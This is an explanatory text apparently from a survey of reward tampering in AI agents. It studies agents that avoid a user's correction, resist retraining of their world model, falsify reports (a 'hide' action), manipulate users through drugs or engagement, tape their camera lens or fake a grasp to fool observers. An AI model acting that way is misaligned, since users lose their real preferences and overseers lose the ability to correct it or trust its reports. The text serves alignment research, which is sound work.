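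A designer could add penalties to the current reward function for breaking the terminal, listening to the fool or starting something irreversible. The TI-ignoring agent would respect these penalties because it scores every plan with that function. Everitt and Hutter suggest this approach but leave open whether anyone can write penalties that work in a complicated environment. The approach also relies heavily on a reward function that is being trained because nobody could write it correctly from the start.

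### When approval is itself the reward

In the cases so far, feedback has been used to train the reward function. Some reward functions instead take feedback as an input, like the image from the camera, for example by counting thumbs-up. Freezing such a function doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the feedback.

A small change to the two-action model shows this. The adviser whom the agent last asked now looks at whatever the agent collects. The expert gives a thumbs-up for a diamond, the fool gives one for a rock, and the reward function counts thumbs-up. The agent again starts at the expert. Trying twice for a diamond yields an expected 0.5 thumbs-up, while asking the fool and then collecting a rock yields 1. The standard agent had the same figures in the original model, but now both kinds of current-reward-function agent have them too. Judging future outcomes by the current reward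 function makes no difference here, because the function never changes and counts a thumbs-up from the fool like any other.

Write $D_t$ for the feedback at time $t$ and $RM$ for the reward model. When feedback trains the function, a current-reward-function agent at time $k$ maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k), \qquad \text{where } \Theta_k = RM(D_1, \ldots, D_k).$$

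Only feedback the agent already has appears here, and no action can change it. When the function reads approval, the agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t, D_t; \Theta_k)$$

instead. The parameters still belong to the present, but $D_t$ now belongs to the future, and the agent can influence it.

The same act, with the same effect on the user, can therefore be worthwhile under one design and pointless under the other. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that invents *hedonium*, a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, and gives its user an unlimited supply. If the user's ratings train the reward function, a TI-ignoring agent gains nothing from the drug, because its current function scores the future by the diamonds in it, regardless of the drugged user's praise. If the function counts the praise itself, the agent has a strong incentive to supply the drug.

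One example on their list may describe something that has already happened. A social network optimizes the number of "likes" its users give. It could find content that each user really values. It could also wear down the user's judgment until the user likes whatever it serves. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) raises a similar worry about an assistant that maximizes the satisfaction its users report. Such an assistant might nudge people towards preferences that are more predictable, or that machine-made suggestions happen to suit. (Later work has looked for this sort of influence in chatbots.)

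*Solving math word problems* argues that watching for manipulation and penalizing it, the obvious response, works only for tampering that people can detect. A photograph placed over a camera lens is easy to recognize once somebody looks. It is much less clear how anyone would tell whether a system had changed what its users want, particularly if it did so through thousands of small decisions that each looked harmless.

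A change in preferences isn't always clearly corruption. A robot that truthfully explains what diamonds cost may persuade its user to ask for rocks. Everitt and Hutter avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that the user has one fixed intended task, so manipulation moves the user's preferences away from the original ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption of fixed preferences and proposes that a system aim at its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to constraints such as a limit on how far it may shift the person's preferences or beliefs. Such constraints rule out some manipulative plans but don't remove the system's incentive to pursue them, and somebody still has to measure the shift.

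### One kind of tampering or two?

The August 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper treats feedback tampering as a separate problem, with its own section between those on reward function tampering and input tampering. The 2021 version, published in *Synthese*, has only two problems and counts feedback tampering as a kind of reward function tampering.

The 2021 version made the merger possible by redefining reward function tampering. A user who trains a reward function expects it to eventually match the intended one if certain conditions hold. These usually include that the agent doesn't edit the program or tamper with the training feedback. Under the new definition, an agent tampers with its reward function if it causes any of these conditions to fail, so rewriting the code and misleading the user both count.

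Under this definition, an agent can also tamper by avoiding someone. The 2021 gridworld starts with a function that wrongly rewards gathering rocks. If the agent passes over the user's square, the user corrects the function, and the conditions forbid the agent to walk around the user. A TI-considering agent walks around the user anyway and gathers rocks. It doesn't touch the parameter squares or the reward function, but it has tampered because it prevented the correction that the designer was counting on.

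A TI-ignoring agent on the same board gathers diamonds, as the user intended, whereas in the two-action model it stuck to rocks. It doesn't seek advice in either model. Here the user happens to stand on its way, so it gets corrected without taking an extra action, while in the two-action model it would have to use an action to visit the expert.

*Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, keeps the older division. It lists rewriting the reward function, influencing the users who train it and manipulating its inputs as three separate kinds of tampering, although it uses the newer gridworld as its example. Either division works for current-reward-function agents as long as one tracks whether feedback changes the reward function or enters it as an input. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to corrupt feedback that changes the function, but every agent discussed so far may have a reason to corrupt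 feedback that enters as an input. The 2019 version puts the social network under feedback tampering, but a network that simply counts likes belongs under input tampering, along with the fake diamonds on the camera.

Some cases involve both input tampering and corrupted feedback. In one real experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to the people watching to be holding the object. Everitt and Hutter list this under input tampering, and the trick does work like a photograph in front of a lens. But the robot's reward function was trained on those people's judgments, so misleading them also corrupted the feedback.

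### Demski's easy and hard problems

Abram Demski drew a related distinction in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), before either version appeared. He uses the *easy problem of wireheading* to mean the standard agent's incentive to hack the system that gives it reward. Observation-utility agents, such as Dewey's, solve this problem.

The *hard problem* appears when such an agent's utility function has to refer to a person. Demski points out that the designer must define how much the human likes a plan, and that the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition picks out. A robot that scores its plans by how pleased the user will be when the results arrive can raise its score by making the user easier to please, even if its utility function never changes. Scoring plans by how pleased the user would be *now* avoids this form of manipulation, but the designer must then specify the user's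 present judgment in a form that the robot can apply to futures the user has never seen.

In a reply to readers of the 2019 version, Everitt wrote that Demski's easy problem corresponds to reward function tampering, the hard problem to feedback tampering, and the observation-utility agent to current-reward-function optimization. Everitt added that input tampering doesn't fit Demski's distinction.

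The match is useful but rough. A function that counts thumbs-up is about the plainest example of the hard problem, since the agent gains by making a person easier to satisfy. In Everitt's terms, though, its problem is input tampering, which is supposed to lie outside the distinction. The 2021 classification fits even less well, because it counts feedback tampering as a kind of reward function tampering, which would make the hard problem a special case of the easy one. Demski asks whether the designer can say what the agent should value without referring to a person the agent can influence, while Everitt and Hutter ask which part of the reward process the agent corrupts.

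Demski describes a third kind of agent that might avoid the hard problem. An *approval-directed* agent takes whichever single action a person would most approve of, and doesn't plan to maximize approval over the whole episode. It would have no reason to manipulate its user now to get better ratings later. The difficulties, according to Demski, are that the agent needs a trustworthy model of what people would approve of and may lose out to agents that plan ahead.

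*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) studies agents that learn from a supervisor's approval and don't need to plan for approval beyond their next action. Standard learning algorithms still give these agents an incentive to tamper, because a single action can corrupt the approval they learn from.

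## Reward computed from the agent's world model

A robot that plans ahead needs a model of where the diamonds are, including those its camera can't currently see. If its reward depended on that model instead of the camera image, taping a photograph of diamonds to the lens would not increase its reward, provided the model also included the photograph. Hibbard (2011) proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* as an answer to the delusion box. The idea came from everyday experience. A dog owner can judge that the dogs are resting happily in the kitchen without seeing or hearing them, and a film on television changes what the owner sees but not what the owner believes about the house.

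### Hibbard's proposal and its later forms

Hibbard's agent computes its utility in two steps. It first looks for the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, by maximizing $P(h \mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$. Here $|q|$ is the length of the program, so a longer program wins only if it fits the history better. This program becomes the agent's world model. The agent then computes

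$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

where each $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. The agent can't be sure which of them is true, so it weights the utility of each by its probability. If utility is 1 when a diamond is in the goal area and 0 otherwise, $u(h)$ is simply the probability that the model gives to a diamond being there.

The history has to include the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the agent tapes a picture to its lens, the history then contains both the taping and the image that follows, so the model can attribute the image to the tape.

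Hibbard worked through two small examples. In the first, the world consists of three on-off values. The agent sees two of them and gets utility for guessing the third, but it can also replace what it sees with anything else. The values follow a fixed rule, except that one of them breaks it in 1% of steps. The agent can keep guessing well only if it keeps watching the actual values, and Hibbard proved that it does not alter its observations. In the second example, the agent has to predict a value that can change at random every fourth step. It is right 87.5% of the time if it watches and 50% of the time if it fakes its observations.

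Hibbard concluded that such agents generally won't delude themselves, because they need accurate estimates to get utility. But both examples reward the agent for correct guesses, which makes accurate information valuable at every step. A robot rewarded for diamonds isn't rewarded for guessing correctly. Even an agent that is can lose its reason to avoid delusion, as Hibbard noted, because in a fully predictable world it no longer needs to observe anything once it has learned the rule.

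Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides each state in the agent's model into an inner state, such as where the diamonds are, and a delusion, which determines what the agent perceives. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state can't raise that utility by changing the delusion, but if utility depends on the reward the agent perceives, the agent has the same incentive to delude itself as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent. A good world model represents both diamonds and images of diamonds, so computing reward from the model helps only if the reward depends on the diamonds themselves.

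In the 2019 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter described an agent that infers the present state of the world from its history, uses its model to predict the states each plan would lead to, and adds up $R(S_t)$ over those states. The 2021 version replaces the states with *belief states*. A belief state $B_t$ summarizes whatever in the agent's history helps it predict what comes next. It might be a list of probabilities for where each diamond is, or it might be the internal activity of a neural network, with no explicit entry for diamonds at all. At time $k$ the agent maximizes the expected value of

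$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(B^k_t; \Theta_k),$$

where $B^k_t$ is the belief that the predictive model in use at time $k$ would form from the actions and observations up to time $t$. Observations still keep the beliefs tied to the world, but they no longer enter the reward function directly.

### The taped lens, with Bayes' rule

Suppose the agent can't yet see the goal area and gives a probability of 0.2 to a diamond being there. Call that event $D$. The agent tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens, faces the goal area and gets an image with a diamond in it, $I$. Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

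$$P(D \mid I) = \frac{P(I \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(I \mid D)\,P(D) + P(I \mid \neg D)\,P(\neg D)}.$$

If the model includes tape, it predicts a diamond in the image whether or not the goal area contains one, so both $P(I \mid D)$ and $P(I \mid \neg D)$ are 1:

$$P(D \mid I) = \frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8} = 0.2.$$

The image tells the agent nothing, and its belief stays where it was. If the model has no concept of tape, it expects an empty goal area to look empty, so $P(I \mid \neg D)$ is 0:

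$$P(D \mid I) = \frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 0.8} = 1.$$

Now the agent is certain that the diamond exists, though it may not, and a reward based on its belief is as wrong as one based on the image. If the agent instead thinks there is an even chance that somebody else has taped its lens, $P(I \mid \neg D)$ is 0.5 and its belief in the diamond rises to one third.

Altered images can mislead today's learned world models. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents with such models, explains that deliberate changes to camera images can shift what an agent believes about the present, what futures it imagines and what it does next.

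If the world model doesn't represent the tape, the agent doesn't favour the trick at first, because the model doesn't predict that it will do anything. But after a few visits to the fake-diamond square, the model may learn that diamonds appear in view afterwards and wrongly predict that visits put diamonds in the goal area. The predicted states would then contain diamonds, so the agent would keep going back.

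### Why the current model has to do the scoring

An agent that can edit its own world model could deliberately delete its concept of tape, then tape the picture on and believe from then on that the goal area contains a diamond. If the agent scored plans by the beliefs it will actually hold, this plan would score 1, the same as delivering a real diamond. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that would make its user believe the world is perfect. They call the agent's behaviour *belief tampering*.

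The superscript $k$ in $B^k_t$ means that the agent's present model evaluates every future, which removes the incentive to alter the model. The present model still includes tape, so it predicts the deletion, the taping and the image, and its belief about the diamond stays at 0.2 throughout. Under the altered model, the diamond's presence would be certain, but that model isn't used to compute the reward. Current-reward-function optimization likewise scores every future with $\Theta_k$.

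The 2019 design reaches the same result more directly, because its score doesn't depend on future beliefs. The score is based on how many diamonds the current model predicts, and the model predicts that deleting a concept will produce none. Everitt and Hutter also drew a diagram with a node for the agent's memory. The only path from memory to later reward runs through the agent's next action, so the agent can have an incentive to make its memory more informative but has none to falsify it.

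These arguments assume that the current model is right about tape. Freezing a model that already lacks the concept would preserve the mistake.

### What evidence an agent can expect

A Bayesian agent can't plan to convince itself of something. Write $a$ for its action and $o$ for what it might observe afterwards. Then

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, P(D \mid o, a) = P(D \mid a).$$

For any action, the agent's expected later belief in $D$ equals the probability it now gives to $D$ if it takes that action. It can therefore expect its belief in a diamond to rise if it pushes one in, but not if it only chooses where to look. With a clear lens, the agent has a 20% chance of seeing a diamond, which raises its belief to 1, and an 80% chance of seeing none, which lowers it to 0, so its expected belief is 0.2. With a taped lens, its belief stays at 0.2.

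The equation holds only if the same model predicts and updates, so deceiving a future self can look beneficial when an altered model does the updating. The equation also shows that the 2019 and 2021 designs agree when the reward is the agent's belief in $D$, because the expected belief then equals the predicted probability.

Such a reward gives the agent no reason to tape its lens, but it doesn't give the agent much reason to look either, unless looking helps it choose its next move. Suppose the designer instead pays 1 only when the belief is at least 90%. Suppose also that pushing in the diamond raises the chance of one being there to 0.8:

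| Plan | Average reward if reward equals belief | Average reward if paid only at 90% belief or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tape on a picture | 0.2 | 0 |
| Look with a clear lens | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Push in the diamond without looking | 0.8 | 0 |
| Push in the diamond, then look | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the threshold, the agent has to do the job and check the result. One image may not be enough to reach the threshold, which gives the agent a reason to take another. If the camera is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not a diamond is there, an agent that starts out 20% confident that there is a diamond becomes about 83% confident after one image of a diamond and about 99% confident after two independent ones.

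The threshold also brings back a small incentive to degrade the camera. Because the agent's beliefs must average 0.2, it can reach 90% confidence at most $0.2/0.9$, or about 22%, of the time without moving any diamonds. With a clear lens it gets there 20% of the time. It can gain the other 2 points by blurring the lens slightly, so that an empty goal area occasionally looks full and each apparent sighting leaves it exactly 90% confident. With a threshold of 50% the gain would be much larger, since the right amount of blur would earn reward 40% of the time. If the threshold were below 0.2, the agent would already be collecting reward and would risk losing it by looking through a clear lens. A designer who uses a threshold should therefore set it high.

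### When the model changes

A world model usually keeps learning, so the reward function has to be updated to match it. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that gives more reward for a high first number would encourage state 1 under the first model and state 2 under the second. This can happen without tampering or any change in the world, because ordinary training can rearrange a model's internal numbers.

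A changing model can therefore cause the same time-inconsistency as a changing reward function. A TI-considering agent predicts that its later self will misread its goal, so it may want to preserve its current predictive model. This is a problem for the designer because the agent may resist training that would make the model more accurate. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent would also be satisfied if the reward function were updated along with the model so that together they still expressed the same goal.

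A TI-ignoring agent plans as if the current model will guide all its later actions, and it has no incentive to preserve or change the model. The proof that it has no such incentive assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that nothing else in the world reacts to the model. The designer still has to check after each round of training that the reward function reads the new model correctly. An agent can also be TI-considering about its reward function and TI-ignoring about its world model, or the reverse.

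If the reward function assigns the wrong reward to some belief states, the agent may learn to enter them, which is reward gaming inside the model. Everitt and Hutter find the absence of belief tampering somewhat reassuring, because as long as the agent does not tamper with its model, the relation between the world and the belief states is stable, and someone could in principle learn that relation.

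A reward function may also work well on the agent's current beliefs but poorly on the future beliefs it imagines. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) tested this with a learned world model in a driving simulator. The model had signals about obstacles when it received real images, but these signals did not carry over properly into the futures it imagined for planning. The planner's uncertainty measure did not detect this loss and was no better than chance at telling where there was an obstacle. An agent with belief-based rewards uses imagined beliefs of this kind to score its plans.

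Training must also lead the model to form beliefs about the task. Models usually learn by predicting future observations, and if no observation could reveal whether the goal area contains a diamond, keeping track of the diamond wouldn't improve any prediction. In the taped-lens gridworld, some observations can reveal this. The lens is clear at the start, and a fifth picture clears it again, so a model that has kept track of the real diamond predicts the next clear image better than one that treated the pictures as the real scene. If only some histories reveal the result of the task, a reward function can withhold reward until the agent has produced one of them.

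None of this adds information to the record of actions and observations, so a history-based reward function can express any task that a belief-based one can. The advantage is practical, because the agent has already condensed a long record into a summary that it also uses to plan. Everitt and Hutter left open which kind would be easier to train, and thought the best reward functions might use both.

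### Finding the diamonds in a learned model

The examples so far require someone to find the part of the model that represents diamonds. This is easy if the designer wrote the model by hand and labelled its variables, but a learned model has no labels. Critics of belief-based reward object that nobody knows how to attach a reward to the right concept inside a learned model.

Hibbard saw that the designer has to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer therefore writes a *specification*, such as a description or a set of pictures, and the agent later looks for a match in its model. If the function assigns high utility when John Smith is healthy, the agent has to find both John Smith and health in the model. Hibbard assumed that matching algorithms would exist and did not describe them. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match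 appears later.

A match can also break later, when the agent changes its world model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The new model predicts better, but the old goal no longer determines how good any of its states are. De Blanc noted that a goal defined by observations avoids this crisis, because the agent's sensors stay the same whatever it believes. But such a goal is only a proxy for what the designer wants in the world, and the agent may manipulate it.

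De Blanc also tried a repair on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that the corridor has five. De Blanc looked for a mapping $\phi$ from the new positions to the old ones, and another from the old to the new, that made the movements and observations in the two models match as closely as possible. If $U$ is the old utility function, $U(\phi(s))$ then gives the utility of a new position $s$. The best of ten runs matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The method handles only small models with a finite number of states, and de Blanc called it ad hoc.

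John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that the difficulty begins even before the agent learns anything new, because people's values refer to things in their own models of the world. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, which they infer from what they see and hear, and they want these things to be as they should be, not just look that way. But some of the things people care about may not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Using that person's model of the world may make the AI's predictions wrong, but in a better model the goal may refer to nothing.

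Training a reward function on examples doesn't by itself solve this. Suppose a user labels a thousand scenes by whether the goal area contains a diamond, and the camera works in all of them. A function based on the model's estimate of whether a diamond is there would fit the labels perfectly, but so would one based on its prediction of the camera image. The two functions give different rewards only when the camera image is misleading, for example because someone has covered the lens. The user would need to include such scenes and label them correctly, which is possible only for tricks the user knows about.

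Hibbard replied that a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't write a good function of observations either. For agents that work in the physical world, Hibbard expected designers to know enough to write specifications that match the agent's model. This is a fair point, but a function of observations only has to identify a pattern in the sensor readings, whereas a specification has to match something in a model whose structure the designer doesn't know in advance.

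A second reply is that many of our concepts are useful to anyone who wants to predict the world. Wentworth gives the example of trees. Examining one tree tells you a good deal about others, so even an alien or an AI with a very different model could recognize the pattern. Diamonds should be at least as easy. A model that has learned from human language might also contain the concept people mean by "diamond". That would make a pointer possible, but somebody would still have to find the concept and make the reward depend on it, because an AI can understand a request perfectly while its training rewards something else.

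There may be no correct translation for ghosts. People who stop believing in ghosts decide for themselves what to do about the things they valued. An agent could try to learn how its user would want such cases settled, but it would then be learning from the user again. So the objection has much less force for a robot that moves diamonds than for an assistant whose job is to make someone's life go well.

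### A small test with false reports

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) shows what a state-based measure can achieve when the designer supplies the right concepts by hand. It responds to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for a child. In the experiments, people in a small simulated world ask for water. A learner has two steps to bring it, but gets more reward for a task of its own. A separate measure rates how acceptable each action is for the person asking, from 0 to 1. If any action rates at least 0.5, the learner may choose only among those that do.

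Balogh then added an action called "hide", which earns a high reward, leaves the person without water for another step and corrupts the evidence. In one variant, the report on the action is always "fine". In the other, the person asking disappears from the learner's view one step before the deadline, and nobody observes the failure.

One learner took its ratings from the reports. It gave hiding the full rating of 1 and hid on virtually every step, with someone waiting about half the time. Its real rate of harm was 0.264 per step, 22 times the unavoidable level, while the reported rate was 0. A second learner took its ratings from changes in the person's state. When hiding would deprive someone of their water, it rated hiding at 0.2 from the first example it observed, and its harm stayed at the unavoidable level of 0.012 per step. The results were the same whether hiding was available from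 the start or only after training, although Balogh had expected the timing to matter.

The second learner did well even when the person vanished from view, largely because Balogh's list of harms counted a request that disappeared before water was delivered as a failure. That rule wouldn't catch a learner that could fake the delivery, so that the person appeared to have received water. Balogh suggests that the person's thanks would then have to serve as evidence, which would bring back the problem of corrupted feedback. The designer also supplied the states, the list of harms and a model of the ordinary actions, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent could find those concepts in a model it had learned.

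### Planners that exploit their own model

Even if the reward refers to the right concept, a planner may find plans that succeed only in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber observed this in *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 random playthroughs of a shooting game, trained a model to imitate the game, and then trained a controller entirely inside the model. The controller had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, though no movements have these effects in the real game.

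Ha and Schmidhuber could make the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called temperature. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures and compared its scores in the model with its scores in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
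| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was nearly perfect in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. Raising the temperature made the model more random, so its errors were harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the model too hard to learn in.

Everitt and Hutter treat this as a different problem from belief tampering, though the two look similar. Their claim that an agent has no reason to falsify its beliefs applies when the planner and the model together make up the agent, whereas in Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment the planner alone is the agent and exploits the model as its environment. Everitt and Hutter also expect this failure to be less dangerous than tampering, because an agent that plans with a false model of physics will usually be ineffective, while a tampering agent can remain capable as it pursues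 the wrong goal.

That is reassuring only if the model's errors are about things the agent needs to function. A model could be right about walls, motors and locks, with its only error being that it classifies pictures of diamonds as diamonds. A planner that exploited this error would be fully capable and would fill the building with pictures of diamonds.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect such errors. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. If the planner can choose among all policies, including those that change over time, every model is exploitable unless it gives the same ranking of policies as the real world, or all policies tie in one of the two rankings. The paper also proves that a flawed reward function in the real world could produce any such reversal, so a planner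 with an inaccurate model may behave just like one with a bad goal. Limiting how far ahead the agent plans can keep the reversals small.

The planner won't necessarily choose the worse policy in a reversed pair, but searching makes that more likely. If a model wrongly gives the highest score to 1% of worthless plans, a planner that checks 500 of them will almost certainly find at least one. *Second Thoughts* (2026) describes the same risk and tries to reduce it by comparing each imagined plan with repeated predictions of what the agent would have done anyway. The method matched or beat the best alternative on 15 of 18 simulated control tasks. However, repeated predictions from one model will all contain any error that the model always makes, such as mistaking every picture of a diamond for a diamond.

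## Learning the user's reward function without being able to steer the result

Belief-based reward deals with false camera images, but the robot still needs a reward function to apply to its beliefs. If people's feedback trains that function, the problem of the expert and the fool returns. Current-reward-function optimization removes the robot's incentive to seek out bad advice but gives it no incentive to seek out good advice. A different approach treats what the user wants as a fact about the world, like the position of a wall. The robot can learn this fact, with help from a good adviser, but can't change it. Reward learning that works this way is called *uninfluenceable*.

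### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains how such learning differs from learning that an agent can steer. In its example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to aim for and accepts whatever that parent answers. The banker's reward function $R_B$ then gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's function $R_D$ gives only 1, because its reward is harder to get. A child who maximizes the reward it ends up with would therefore prefer to hear "banker".

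In general, the agent takes $n$ actions and makes an observation after each, which gives a complete history $h_n$. A learning process $\rho$ uses that history to assign each reward function a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. The child's process gives $R_B$ a probability of 1 after either parent says "banker", and $R_D$ a probability of 1 after either says "doctor". The agent is also unsure which environment $\mu$ it is in, and a prior $\xi$ gives the probability of each. For the child, each environment specifies the answer that each parent would give.

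Because a reward function is just a list of numbers, one can average several of them. The expected reward function after a complete history is

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R.$$

A learning process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history $h_m$, the average

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent might follow. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push the expected result towards a function it finds easier to satisfy.

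An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. There must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments, so that the agent learns about its reward function only by learning which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The child's learning process can be of any of these types, depending on what the child believes about its parents:

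| The child's belief | Expected function if it asks the mother | Expected function if it asks the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on "banker" and "doctor" | half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | unriggable but influenceable |
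| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns the same fact by asking either one. If the child knows how they disagree, it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask.

When all four pairs are equally likely, the child can't improve its odds of hearing "banker", but no rule $\eta$ fits its learning process. In one of the four environments, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of $R_B$ while still thinking that the father might say either, so $\eta$ must assign $R_B$ to this environment. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of $R_D$, so $\eta$ must assign $R_D$ to the same environment, which contradicts the first assignment.

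### Unriggable learning can still go wrong

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent's beliefs about its environment change as it makes observations, but it can't expect them to move in a particular direction, just as the robot couldn't expect a taped lens to raise its belief in a diamond. If $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over the complete histories that policy $\pi$ could produce from $h_m$, the definition therefore gives

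$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\big] = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi).$$

The policy $\pi$ doesn't appear on the right, so the agent's choice of policy makes no difference to the average.

The converse needs a further condition. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white and gets reward if white wins, or plays black and gets reward if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent gets reward for losing, which is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap.

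They proved that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if the set of possible environments is large enough. A set that includes every deterministic environment is always large enough. A deterministic environment fixes in advance what the agent would observe after each sequence of actions. The counterpart leaves the agent's predictions unchanged and gives the same expected reward function after each complete history, but it may compute that expectation from different reward functions.

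In the child's case, with all four pairs equally likely, the counterpart assigns $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ if both parents would say "banker", the mirror image if both would say "doctor", and an equal mixture if they would disagree. When the mother says "banker", the father might still say either, so the expected function is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B,$$

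exactly as before. Since the expected functions match, the same policies are optimal under both processes. The chess agent's process also has such a counterpart, and an agent that maximized it would still make the swap. So it isn't enough for the agent to learn about a fixed fact. The designer also has to choose a fact that corresponds to what the user wants.

Riggable learning can also lead an agent to give up reward under every function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother now loses 1 point under either reward function. The child gets 10 − 1 = 9 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father, so it asks the mother, even though $R_B$ and $R_D$ both give a higher score for asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way, while an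 agent with a riggable process always would for some reassignment of the reward functions.

### Feedback as evidence

*Direct learning* is one way to build an uninfluenceable process. Write $\Theta_*$ for the parameters of the intended reward function, which the agent doesn't know. The agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} R(S_t; \Theta_*),$$

and uses feedback $D_t$ only as evidence about $\Theta_*$. In the causal influence diagram, arrows run from $\Theta_*$ to the rewards and to the feedback, but no arrow runs into $\Theta_*$. Every path from feedback to reward goes through the agent's own later actions, so Everitt and Hutter conclude that the agent can only want feedback to be more informative.

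This conclusion depends on assumptions like those for current-reward-function optimization. The feedback must not affect anything else in the world, and it must give information only about the user's preferences. The reward also must not depend on the feedback itself, so direct learning doesn't help a robot whose reward function counts thumbs-up.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that its user wants rocks or diamonds, and the fool says "rock". The robot needs a *likelihood*, the probability of this answer under each possible preference. The fool always says "rock", so the correct likelihood is 1 in both cases:

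$$P(\text{wants rocks} \mid \text{“rock”}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 0.5.$$

The robot has learned nothing. If it instead trusts the fool like the expert, it assumes that a user who wants diamonds would never produce the answer "rock":

$$P(\text{wants rocks} \mid \text{“rock”}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1.$$

Now it is certain that the user wants rocks, and it has no reason to ask anyone else.

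With the correct likelihood, the robot does have a reason to visit the expert. Take the probabilities from the two-action model, where collecting a rock always succeeds and trying for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, but give the robot ten actions. If it collects ten rocks without asking, it expects 10 × 0.5 = 5 points. If it asks the expert first, it has nine actions left and expects

$$0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times (9 \times 0.25) = 5.625.$$

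So it asks. With five actions the two plans tie, and with fewer it collects rocks without asking.

The same calculation solves the problem of the adviser at the door, where neither current-reward-function agent could tell good advice from bad. The robot leaves the door open for both visitors. If the visitor is the expert and the robot has heard only from the fool, it expects 6.125 points with the door open and 4.5 with it locked. If the visitor is the fool and the robot has already learned that the user wants diamonds, it expects 2.5 points with the door open and 2.25 with it locked, because locking takes an action. The fool's visit does no harm. The user can expect 2.25 diamonds after the expert's visit and 2.5 after the fool's, whereas the TI-ignoring agent, which also left the door open, delivered only 0.25 after the fool's.

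To see these benefits, the agent has to include in each imagined future what it would learn there. Everitt and Hutter note that it is tempting instead to estimate $\Theta_*$ from the feedback so far and use this estimate to score every imagined future, which would produce a TI-ignoring agent. With ten actions, that agent would value asking the expert at 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, because it would expect to go on collecting rocks at even odds whatever the expert said.

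An agent that does this can also avoid some of the TI-ignoring agent's other failures. It has a reason to repair the terminal where its user gives ratings, because the ratings would help it choose better. And if it can predict that its user will want no more than a million diamonds, it has a reason not to start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop.

### Where the likelihood comes from

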